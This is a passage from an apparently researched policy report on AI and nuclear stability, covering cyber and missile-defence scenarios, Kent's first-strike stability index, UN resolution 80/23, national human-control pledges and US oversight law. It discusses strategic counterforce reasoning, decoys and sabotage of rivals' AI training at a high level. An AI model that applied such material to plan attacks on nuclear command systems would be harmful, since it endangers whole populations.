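A could also try to stop B from ordering retaliation. AI might help A find mobile command posts or target early-warning satellites, but Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could help. An intruder might disable warning sensors, change the data they send or delay a launch order. Anthropic's Mythos model has discovered software vulnerabilities, and Pimpale thinks attackers could use such flaws to confuse or slow a state's response even if the flaws did not let them take control.

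If a country planned to launch its silo-based missiles within ten minutes of a warning, a cyberattack that delayed the launch by five minutes might be as useful to an attacker as hundreds of additional warheads.

But A would find it hard to rely on such an attack. B's most important networks may use different software and radio frequencies, or no digital equipment at all. A would probably need access long before the war, and B might discover it and conclude that A was preparing to attack. A also could not test the attack on the real network. It would have to build a copy from what its spies had learned, and it might find a mistake in the copy only after B had launched its missiles.

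Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. A British submarine commander who judges that Britain has been destroyed opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so using AI to find their exact location would not make them easier to destroy.

### Missile defence against the survivors

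Missile defences matter most after a first strike, when few missiles are left for them to stop. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Suppose A has the same number, each of B's missiles carries one warhead, and A spreads its interceptors as evenly as possible.

| Chance that A destroys each launcher | Launchers left, out of 100 | Warheads that get past the interceptors |
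|---|---|---|
| 27% | 73 | about 49 |
| 81% | 19 | about 3 |

In this example, better tracking means that 3 warheads land instead of 49, with no change to the defences. B might therefore see a small defence system as a serious threat, even if A had built it to defend against a country with a few missiles.

Decoys would greatly weaken the defence, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space. If each of B's 19 surviving missiles released four convincing decoys, the interceptors would face 95 objects instead of 19, and about 14 warheads would land.

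AI could help tell decoys from warheads by combining data from several sensors. But the software needs examples of B's decoys to learn from, and B has good reason to hide them. B could even behave misleadingly in missile tests that it knows A is watching, so that the software learns the wrong patterns. The interceptors are also expensive. Winter-Levy estimates that a new American system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

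A perfect defence against missiles would still leave B with other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as a torpedo like Russia's or a small device smuggled into A's territory before a war.

### A measure of first-strike stability

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler introduced a formula for measuring how much each side would gain by attacking first. Kent restated it in a 2008 memoir, also from RAND. Analysts had usually compared starting a nuclear war with remaining at peace. Kent thought that leaders in a severe crisis might instead compare striking first with being struck first.

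The cost of a nuclear war to A is

*C*<sub>A</sub> = *D*<sub>A</sub> + 0.3(1 − *D*<sub>B</sub>)

where *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of A's and B's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts it as a cost to A if B escapes damage. Kent gave this a weight of 0.3, on the assumption that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about harming the other. B's cost has the same form.

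The stability index multiplies two ratios:

(A's cost if A strikes first ÷ A's cost if B strikes first) × (B's cost if B strikes first ÷ B's cost if A strikes first)

The index is 1 when neither side gains anything by striking first, and close to 0 when at least one side could avoid nearly all the damage by doing so.

Suppose that B has 100 single-warhead launchers and that A's weapons are on submarines that B cannot find. A can destroy 90 per cent of B's assets whoever strikes first. B can destroy 90 per cent of A's assets with all 100 warheads, 80 per cent with 73 and 35 per cent with 19. A's loss is the share of its own assets destroyed plus 0.3 times the share of B's assets that survives. If A strikes first and destroys 81 per cent of B's launchers (*q* = 0.81), B has 19 warheads left and A's loss is 0.35 + 0.3(1 − 0.9), or 0.38. If B strikes first, A's loss is 0.9 + 0.03, or 0.93.

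| *q* | A's cost: A first / B first | B's cost: B first / A first | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.83 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 1.10 | 0.35 |

Most of the fall in the index comes from A's side. B has little to gain from striking first, because A's submarines will destroy 90 per cent of B's assets anyway. B would do better to make sure it launches its missiles before A's arrive.

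If B could reliably launch all 100 missiles on warning, A would gain nothing by attacking first and the index would rise to 1. A force that a false alarm could set off would therefore get the formula's best score. Kent knew the index left out such dangers, and distinguished first-strike stability, which depends on the forces and their readiness, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misjudged intentions. Kent did not believe that crisis stability could be measured.

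Kent also studied how missile defences would affect the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. In one example, each side could stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union struck first, the United States would have 3,800 warheads left to retaliate with, and Soviet defences could stop them all. If the United States struck first, 3,200 Soviet warheads would still reach American territory. The defences were equal, but the Soviet Union had far more warheads capable of destroying silos, so only it could prevent retaliation by striking first.

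Kent found that stability was lowest when both sides had medium-sized defences. After a briefing, an official from the American missile defence programme pointed to roughly the least stable point on Kent's chart and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent and Thaler concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) that nationwide defences built in competition with an opponent's missiles would generally reduce stability.

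The index can be fairly high when only one side has very strong defences. That side is safe whether or not it strikes first, and its opponent suffers terribly either way, so neither gains much by striking first. But the weaker side would no longer be able to deter the stronger one.

### The AI capabilities gap argument

Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could give one country this kind of dominance by the mid-2030s, mainly by lowering its military costs. In Pimpale's illustration of the Cold War problem, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, so the defender loses any spending race. If AI did most of the engineering, interceptors might cost only $100,000 while the lagging country still paid $1 million for each missile. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to track launchers, drones to follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

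More accurate missiles could also let the attacker use much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

The figures in this argument are not quite consistent. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but a fall from $10 million to $100,000 per interceptor is a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only make interceptors cost as much as missiles, and B could then restore its advantage by adding cheap decoys.

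Even a tenfold fall would require large savings in production. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. However, Pimpale argues that production costs also include a lot of engineering. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

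Time is another problem for the attacker. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build these systems after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building them. The argument therefore depends on the lead growing, perhaps because AI speeds up its own development.

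Pimpale may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The longer analysis forecast that AI would complete multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even if AI speeds up design, people still have to build satellites, launch them and test whether they work. Pimpale accepts that waiting for experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, however capable the AI became.

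Lalwani and Winter-Levy think nuclear deterrence will probably survive because an attacker has to defeat submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command networks together, while the defender only has to keep the attacker in serious doubt about succeeding. A president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have good reason not to believe it. Large defence systems also take years to build, and rivals would respond in the meantime. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less sure what would happen if AI advanced too quickly for rivals to react.

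Pimpale argues that the country with better AI could defeat each new countermeasure faster than its opponent could invent another. This seems more plausible for software than for physical hiding places. A better program might learn to recognise a new decoy within days, but it cannot see missile trucks that the opponent keeps in a tunnel under a mountain.

An attacker would also have to choose between hiding its new weapons and using them to make threats. Hiding them would give the defender less chance to prepare. Revealing them might win concessions without a war, but the defender would start working on countermeasures.

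### Entanglement

A conventional war could threaten nuclear forces even if neither side intended it to. Conventional and nuclear forces often share bases, sensors or communication networks, a problem that analysts call entanglement. For example, China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might use AI to hunt for DF-26 launchers because the conventional missiles could sink its ships, but the same software would also find the nuclear ones. Chinese leaders could lose nuclear launchers and have no way to tell whether this was a side effect or the start of a disarming strike.

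Early-warning satellites create a similar problem. A satellite that detects long-range nuclear missiles can also detect the launch of shorter-range conventional ones, which makes it a useful target in a conventional war. Destroying it would leave its owner less able to tell whether a nuclear attack was coming. A cyber intrusion into a shared network could be even harder to interpret, because the first signs of spying and sabotage may look the same.

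AI could make these situations more common by allowing armed forces to find and strike more targets in less time. Su and colleagues argue that AI also gives countries without nuclear weapons new ways to threaten nuclear forces and their command systems, and that nuclear-armed states have begun to account for these threats in their doctrines.

Attacks of this kind have already taken place. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged nuclear-capable bombers. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their conflict that year, and uses this to illustrate how AI-aided targeting could provoke nuclear retaliation. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons, so entanglement does not automatically lead to escalation. But neither attack came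 close to disarming its target, and a campaign that destroyed a third of China's launchers in a week would be a far more severe test.

### How threatened states could respond

B's simplest response is to build more launchers. At a *q* of 0.27, 73 of its 100 launchers survived. For 73 to survive at a *q* of 0.81, B would need about 384. A might then see B's expansion as evidence of aggressive plans and buy more missiles to cover the new targets.

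Decoys could protect B more cheaply. If B built three convincing decoys for each of its 100 launchers, and A had only enough weapons to attack 100 targets, A would waste three-quarters of them on decoys. *q* would fall from 0.81 to about 0.20, and about 80 launchers would survive. Most of this protection would disappear if A's software learned to recognise the decoys, so B would still have a reason to build some more launchers.

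B could also send more submarines to sea and move its trucks out of their garrisons. Kent considered this stabilising, even during a crisis, because it makes a first strike less attractive. However, A may mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack. Kent and Thaler also found that a country could improve first-strike stability by secretly keeping missiles banned by a treaty, since its opponent could not target weapons it could not find, though they chose not to emphasise this result.

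A country that was falling behind in AI might try to reduce its rival's lead by disrupting the supply of chips, corrupting training data or sabotaging training runs. Pimpale thinks that such measures would work only if the country acted early, before its rival had trained sufficiently capable systems. That would give the country a reason to act on an uncertain forecast. Bombing data centres would probably start the war that the country was trying to avoid.

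Launch on warning may be the quickest change, at least for a country that already has missiles in silos and a working early-warning system. It does not require B to hide anything, but it makes any false alarm far more dangerous. B's leaders might adopt this policy because they believed A's AI could find their other weapons, even if it could not. A would have trouble proving them wrong without revealing the limits of its sensors, which would show B how to hide its weapons.

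## What international commitments on AI and nuclear weapons cover

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control, and the United Nations General Assembly has passed a resolution calling for them to go further. These are political commitments with no provision for inspections, and a government that broke one would face criticism but no legal claim.

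### What each nuclear-armed state has promised

Several of the promises come from conferences that review the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. Another comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The quotations in the table are from the Arms Control Association.

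| State | Text | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report for the NPT conference, 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Working paper with the United States, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Pakistan | REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | the same actions as in the 2022 paper |
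| China | Joint statement with the United States, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | Report for the NPT conference, 2026 | unspecified, but human judgement has "a decisive role" |
| Israel | none | |
| North Korea | none | |

The 2022 working paper has the broadest specific wording. "Informing" covers steps before the decision, such as warning of an attack, and "executing" covers the steps after it. But a working paper only states the views of the governments that submit it, and the 2022 conference ended without an agreed final document.

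The word "critical" also leaves each government to decide which actions count. Detecting a missile launch is critical to informing a president. Using software to rank a week's intelligence reports might be critical too, if a different ranking would have led to a different decision, but nobody could tell in advance which reports would matter.

Two months earlier, Britain had separately promised in its defence AI strategy that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". A prime minister could order a launch after reading a mistaken AI summary without breaking this promise, because the decision would still be under human political control.

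The American wording has changed slightly. The Biden administration's 2022 policy required a human in the loop for all critical actions. The Trump administration's May 2026 report requires one "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, and does not mention critical actions. The new wording could be stricter, because it makes no exception for minor steps, or looser, because a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy it. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop does not resolve this, because it covers only selecting and authorising targets.

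The REAIM Blueprint, the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea, repeats the 2022 wording and calls it "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. The Arms Control Association lists no endorsement by Russia, China or India, so Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed state besides the original three to have accepted the broader wording.

Pakistan has also told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. But human control may not mean much if people have only seconds to judge an incoming missile, as they reportedly did in Pakistan's conflict with India in May 2025.

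India's promise, which Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri made in February 2026, might extend beyond launch orders. It covers "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include moving them or putting them on alert, but the statement does not list specific decisions.

Russia's position is the least clear of the seven. In comments to the UN on military AI, it called human control of weapons that use AI an important constraint, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is reasonable, but Russia's own promise of "a decisive role" for human judgement is at least as vague. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for automated retaliation, might meet that standard if duty officers still make the final choice.

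Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about who controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. The order could come from officers following standing instructions rather than from a machine, but the law does not guarantee that a person would assess the situation first.

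### The US–China statement

Washington and Beijing took some months to reach their agreement. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), the United States wanted to rank military uses of AI by risk, exchange information on testing, and get China to commit to keeping humans in the loop in nuclear command and control.

China did not agree at first. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the White House National Security Council, said at a conference in June that Beijing had not accepted the American view that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". At the same conference, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell was more hopeful. He thought both countries understood, on some level, the challenges AI posed for nuclear command.

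On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's position had shifted considerably in five months, but the Americans had asked for a broader commitment on command and control, which also includes warning, planning and communications. The leaders also agreed that military AI needed care, but the statement included neither a ranking of risks nor an exchange of information on testing.

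The narrow wording may have made agreement possible. China could accept it without revealing or changing anything about its command systems. A year later, China said in a white paper on arms control that people must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". This statement covers more kinds of weapons, but not the information on which leaders base their decisions.

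### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for broader rules. Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025 and presented the draft to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, on 30 October. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico said the text would create no new process and cost nothing.

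The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. The first three apply until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice. The policies should also state that systems using AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. States are to report on these measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".
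3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

The second paragraph calls for the most practical step, a published policy. Most existing promises are only a sentence long, and a policy could explain which systems they apply to and what the people in charge have to check. The paragraph may not apply to every nuclear-armed state, because the NPT uses "nuclear-weapon states" for only five of the nine.

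The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

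States also voted separately on two paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the Assembly's vote on the fourth operative paragraph as 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions, so 52 countries declined to support even a further discussion. The other paragraph, in the preamble, concerns technical failures, including hallucinations, that could lead to accidental nuclear use. It passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions.

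A resolution like this one does not legally bind the Assembly's members. In a January 2026 paper for RSIS, a school in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani still consider it a significant step. They argue that it creates expectations about responsible behaviour, and they take the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states as evidence that those expectations matter.

### Why the nuclear-armed states did not support it

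Russia said it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear-armed states should do so first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to NC3, and according to RSIS, China abstained for similar reasons. The three Western governments had jointly explained their votes on the nuclear resolutions in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which also said they shared the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

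Their complaint about the benefits is accurate. The preamble mentions opportunities for AI in verifying nuclear disarmament and making it more transparent, but not in spotting a false alarm. Some countries without nuclear weapons made the same criticism. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because a text on AI needed to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought the paragraph on technical failures mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI. In its view, the paragraph might also overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

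The resolution leaves out the benefits of AI, but that does not make its demand for human control unreasonable. It does not prohibit AI in any part of nuclear command, control and communications. A government could use AI to compare infrared signals with those of known missiles and still comply, as long as people controlled and oversaw the system.

The resolution's breadth may have been a bigger obstacle, although the Western governments did not give it as a reason. It covers whole systems, while their own promise covers only critical actions. A network that automatically reroutes messages around a destroyed relay station is part of NC3, and no commander would want to approve each change of route during an attack. The resolution does not define "human control and oversight", so it is unclear whether general supervision of the network would count.

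Pakistan also objected that the resolution ignored risks from AI outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. Egypt also wanted a broader text. It voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in an attempt to win over nuclear-armed states, which it said "still elected to turn their back".

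### The broader resolution on military AI

On the same day, the Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Britain, France and Pakistan were among its co-sponsors, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

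This resolution, 80/58, asked for much less. It arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva and made no demands about nuclear command systems. It followed resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which had asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on military AI. Only 31 countries replied. In the resulting report, Guterres urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that people, not machines, would make any decision to use them.

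The two votes show that Britain and France were willing to discuss military AI at the UN but did not want the Assembly to make demands about their nuclear systems. The United States had become less willing to accept either discussion or demands. It had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but in 2025 objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links this position to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI.

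Klare's explanation fits the vote on military AI better than the vote on nuclear systems. Competition with China may well make Washington wary of any international control over AI, but on the nuclear resolution the United States voted with Russia, its main nuclear rival, as well as with its allies Britain and France. The main division was between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Even so, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian research organisation ORF, lists both this division and rivalry as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

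### UN talks and the ban treaty in 2026

The talks in Geneva took place on 15–17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that most of the discussion was about conventional operations, though many participants insisted that people must make decisions on nuclear use. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary promise to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful.

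The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, based in Geneva, announced a new forum on military AI in October. The forum is part of a centre that the institute set up in the summer with money from all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including the two that had voted against both resolutions. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes the institute's director, Robin Geiss, as vague about what the forum would do. Geiss said the room for human judgement was shrinking, "including in the nuclear domain". He said AI was entering early warning, reconnaissance and other areas one by one, which made it hard to say when people would lose control.

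The institute can bring together officials, companies and researchers, but it cannot negotiate rules for governments. Funding from the US and Russian governments suggests that they accept some expert discussion, though such discussion does not commit them to anything.

On 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty bans nuclear weapons but binds only its parties, none of which has any. Their declaration adds to the political pressure for human control but places no duty on the nuclear-armed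 states.

### Which uses of AI the commitments cover

The table below shows whether the main texts cover conventional counterforce and each of the five functions of NC3. "Yes" means the wording clearly includes the function, and "unclear" means a government could reasonably argue either way. The 2022 paper and the REAIM Blueprint share a row because their wording is the same.

| Use of AI | US–China statement | 2022 paper and REAIM Blueprint | Indian statement | Russian report | Resolution 80/23 |
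|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | no | no | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Planning | no | unclear | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Situation monitoring, including warning | no | if critical | no | unclear | yes |
| Decision-making | final choice only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Force direction | no | if critical | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Conventional counterforce | no | no | no | no | no |

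All the texts cover at least the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Only the resolution clearly covers the other four functions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The promise by Biden and Xi is the best known and the narrowest.

The gap in planning matters more than the gap in force management. If software matched weapons to targets months before a crisis, the president might later choose between options the software had shaped. The 2022 wording covers this only if preparing an option counts as "informing" the later decision.

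Even where a commitment's wording covers a function, human involvement may not prevent a mistake. People took part at every stage of the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026. A similarly false report about nuclear forces could have met the standard of "human control and involvement".

None of the texts covers conventional counterforce, such as using AI to find missile trucks and submarines. This omission is the strongest support for Pakistan's complaint that the resolution ignored risks outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Human control does not prevent a disarming strike, so a rule to address that risk would have to limit what states look for or attack.

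Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and they agree that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. But Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 governments still disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon must be able to identify targets or only to select and attack them, and about whether international law already requires human control. These questions would be harder to settle for a warning network whose owner keeps its design secret.

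### The value of a narrow principle

Even a short promise about launch decisions can give officers and legislators something to cite when someone proposes a more automated system. For example, Lowther and McGiffin's proposed American dead hand includes an automatic mode that would authorise a nuclear response by itself. That mode seems incompatible with the American promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The US–China wording is weaker, because a defender of the system could say that the president had exercised human control by switching it on.

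The Trump administration reversed its predecessor's position on the UN's military AI resolution but stood by the American promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use. This suggests that support for the principle within the American government does not depend on enthusiasm for international agreements. The promise may therefore only describe what nuclear commanders would do anyway.

Rivals learn less from a public promise not to automate launch decisions, because a government that planned to automate them could make the same promise and outsiders could not tell whether it was sincere. A false promise would still carry some risk for the government, since a leak could embarrass it and give its own officials grounds to object.

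Four of the six nuclear-armed states that voted against resolution 80/23 had already endorsed human control or did so within months, so a vote against the resolution does not show that a government rejects human control. The preamble cites the British and French promises with approval. The votes by Israel and North Korea are harder to interpret because neither country has made such a promise.

The vote suggests these governments are reluctant to explain how their promises work. The resolution asked them to publish policies and report on them voluntarily, without harming national security, so secrecy alone is not a convincing reason to refuse. They could have described what a warning officer must check without revealing how the sensors work. Russia's argument that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter first would be more persuasive if they were doing so. As of July 2026, the Arms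 Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

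## Oversight inside the United States, China and Russia

Because no treaty limits AI in nuclear systems, each state decides for itself who can approve such a system, test it or switch it off. The United States has published laws and directives on military AI, though most deal with conventional weapons or AI in general. China and Russia have published little beyond statements of principle.

### What American law requires

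Congress first set a policy on AI in nuclear systems in its annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In the section, Congress first gives its opinion that careful use of AI could make early-warning and communications networks more secure, make planning more efficient and help scientists model how nuclear weapons work. It then states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision.

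Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA protects human action only in carrying out the president's decision, not in the warning and advice that come before it. It names nobody who must approve an AI system and requires no tests or reports. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, overstates this protection by saying that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". If a false AI-generated warning led a president to order a launch, and officers then turned the keys themselves, they would arguably have followed the policy. The executive branch's promise to keep a human in the loop also covers "informing" the president, but a president can change that promise without asking Congress.

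According to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these steps for an "urgent military need".

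Software that classifies a satellite signal or summarises intelligence is not a weapon, so it would probably not need any of these signatures. Even for weapons, the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a commander can decide where and when to deploy a weapon and then let it operate by itself. In June 2026 President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

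The 2026 defence act added several duties that could affect nuclear systems.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09 | Covers autonomous weapons only |
| 1513 | Write security rules for AI suppliers, covering threats such as tampering with training data | Must weigh security against the cost of slowing AI down |
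| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and assess its major systems by January 2028 | "Major" means at least 500 users a year |
| 1535 | Set up a steering committee on advanced AI, which reports to Congress by 31 January 2027 | No staff or budget of its own |

The 500-user threshold could exclude some of the most important systems. A warning tool used only by the crews of a few command posts might fall below the threshold, although a mistake there could do far more harm than a mistake in a program that drafts emails for 50,000 people. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about military AI in general and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon plans to assess systems with few users.

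The steering committee could help close such gaps, because its chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. However, the law requires it to meet only quarterly, and it will cease to exist at the end of 2027. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April 2026. By 30 June there was no public sign that it had, though the law does not require an announcement.

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes separate duties for intelligence agencies under Section 6602 of the act, which involves tracking how well their AI performs, what its limitations are and where its data comes from. This is useful, but a model's overall record does not show whether a particular report is true. Schuler, relaying CNN's investigation of the false report about a Chinese ship, says different organisations use different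 AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The reader of an intelligence report therefore cannot assume that anyone has checked it in a particular way.

### Bills before Congress in 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defence act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If enacted, the ban would be harder to abandon than a presidential promise. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

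The ban would not cover the choice of targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill eight days earlier that would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that restriction. Software could therefore still be used to select the targets for each option in a war plan, and the president would choose between those options.

The committee's draft would also write the approval process for autonomous weapons into law and create a repository of AI failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. Such records could help officials tell whether an error like the one about the Chinese ship was a rare accident or part of a pattern. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds while its testing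 work increased.

Senator Adam Schiff proposed stricter inspection in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target and of the human operators' actions. It would also require continuous monitoring, so that officials could order new tests when a system or its surroundings changed. Software that has passed its tests may behave differently after an update. But like the existing directive, the bill covers weapon systems and would miss most warning and intelligence software.

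The House subcommittee responsible for nuclear forces proposed that the Pentagon report to Congress on nuclear weapons and their command system every four years instead of every two. A nuclear command could adopt and replace several generations of AI between two such reports. The proposal, in the subcommittee's part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would also replace the words "enhance the safety, security, and reliability of" with "sustain and modernize" in the list of what the report must describe. None of the sections in that part of the bill deals with AI.

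The Senate's bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debating it failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' later text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, so Congress had still not passed the act by then.

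### Speed and risk in the Pentagon's plans

In January 2026 Hegseth launched an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". Schuler describes plans for AI to support decisions at every stage from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster.

Hegseth's memo on the strategy is unusually direct about risk. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. In the game models of competition, that judgement amounts to deciding that falling behind is worse than having accidents, before anyone has examined a particular system. Section 1513 instead requires the Pentagon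 to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the benefits of reducing security risks.

The memo is strong evidence that competition affects how the Pentagon treats risk in general, but weaker evidence that it affects how nuclear commands do. The memo covers the whole department, and a rule that suits supply software would conflict with the "never" half of the always/never standard if commanders applied it to missile warning. The administration has since repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, and Scharre and Depp consider nuclear operations a low priority in the Pentagon's AI plans. The strategy therefore seems more likely to affect nuclear decisions through intelligence and conventional targeting than through the nuclear commands' own systems.

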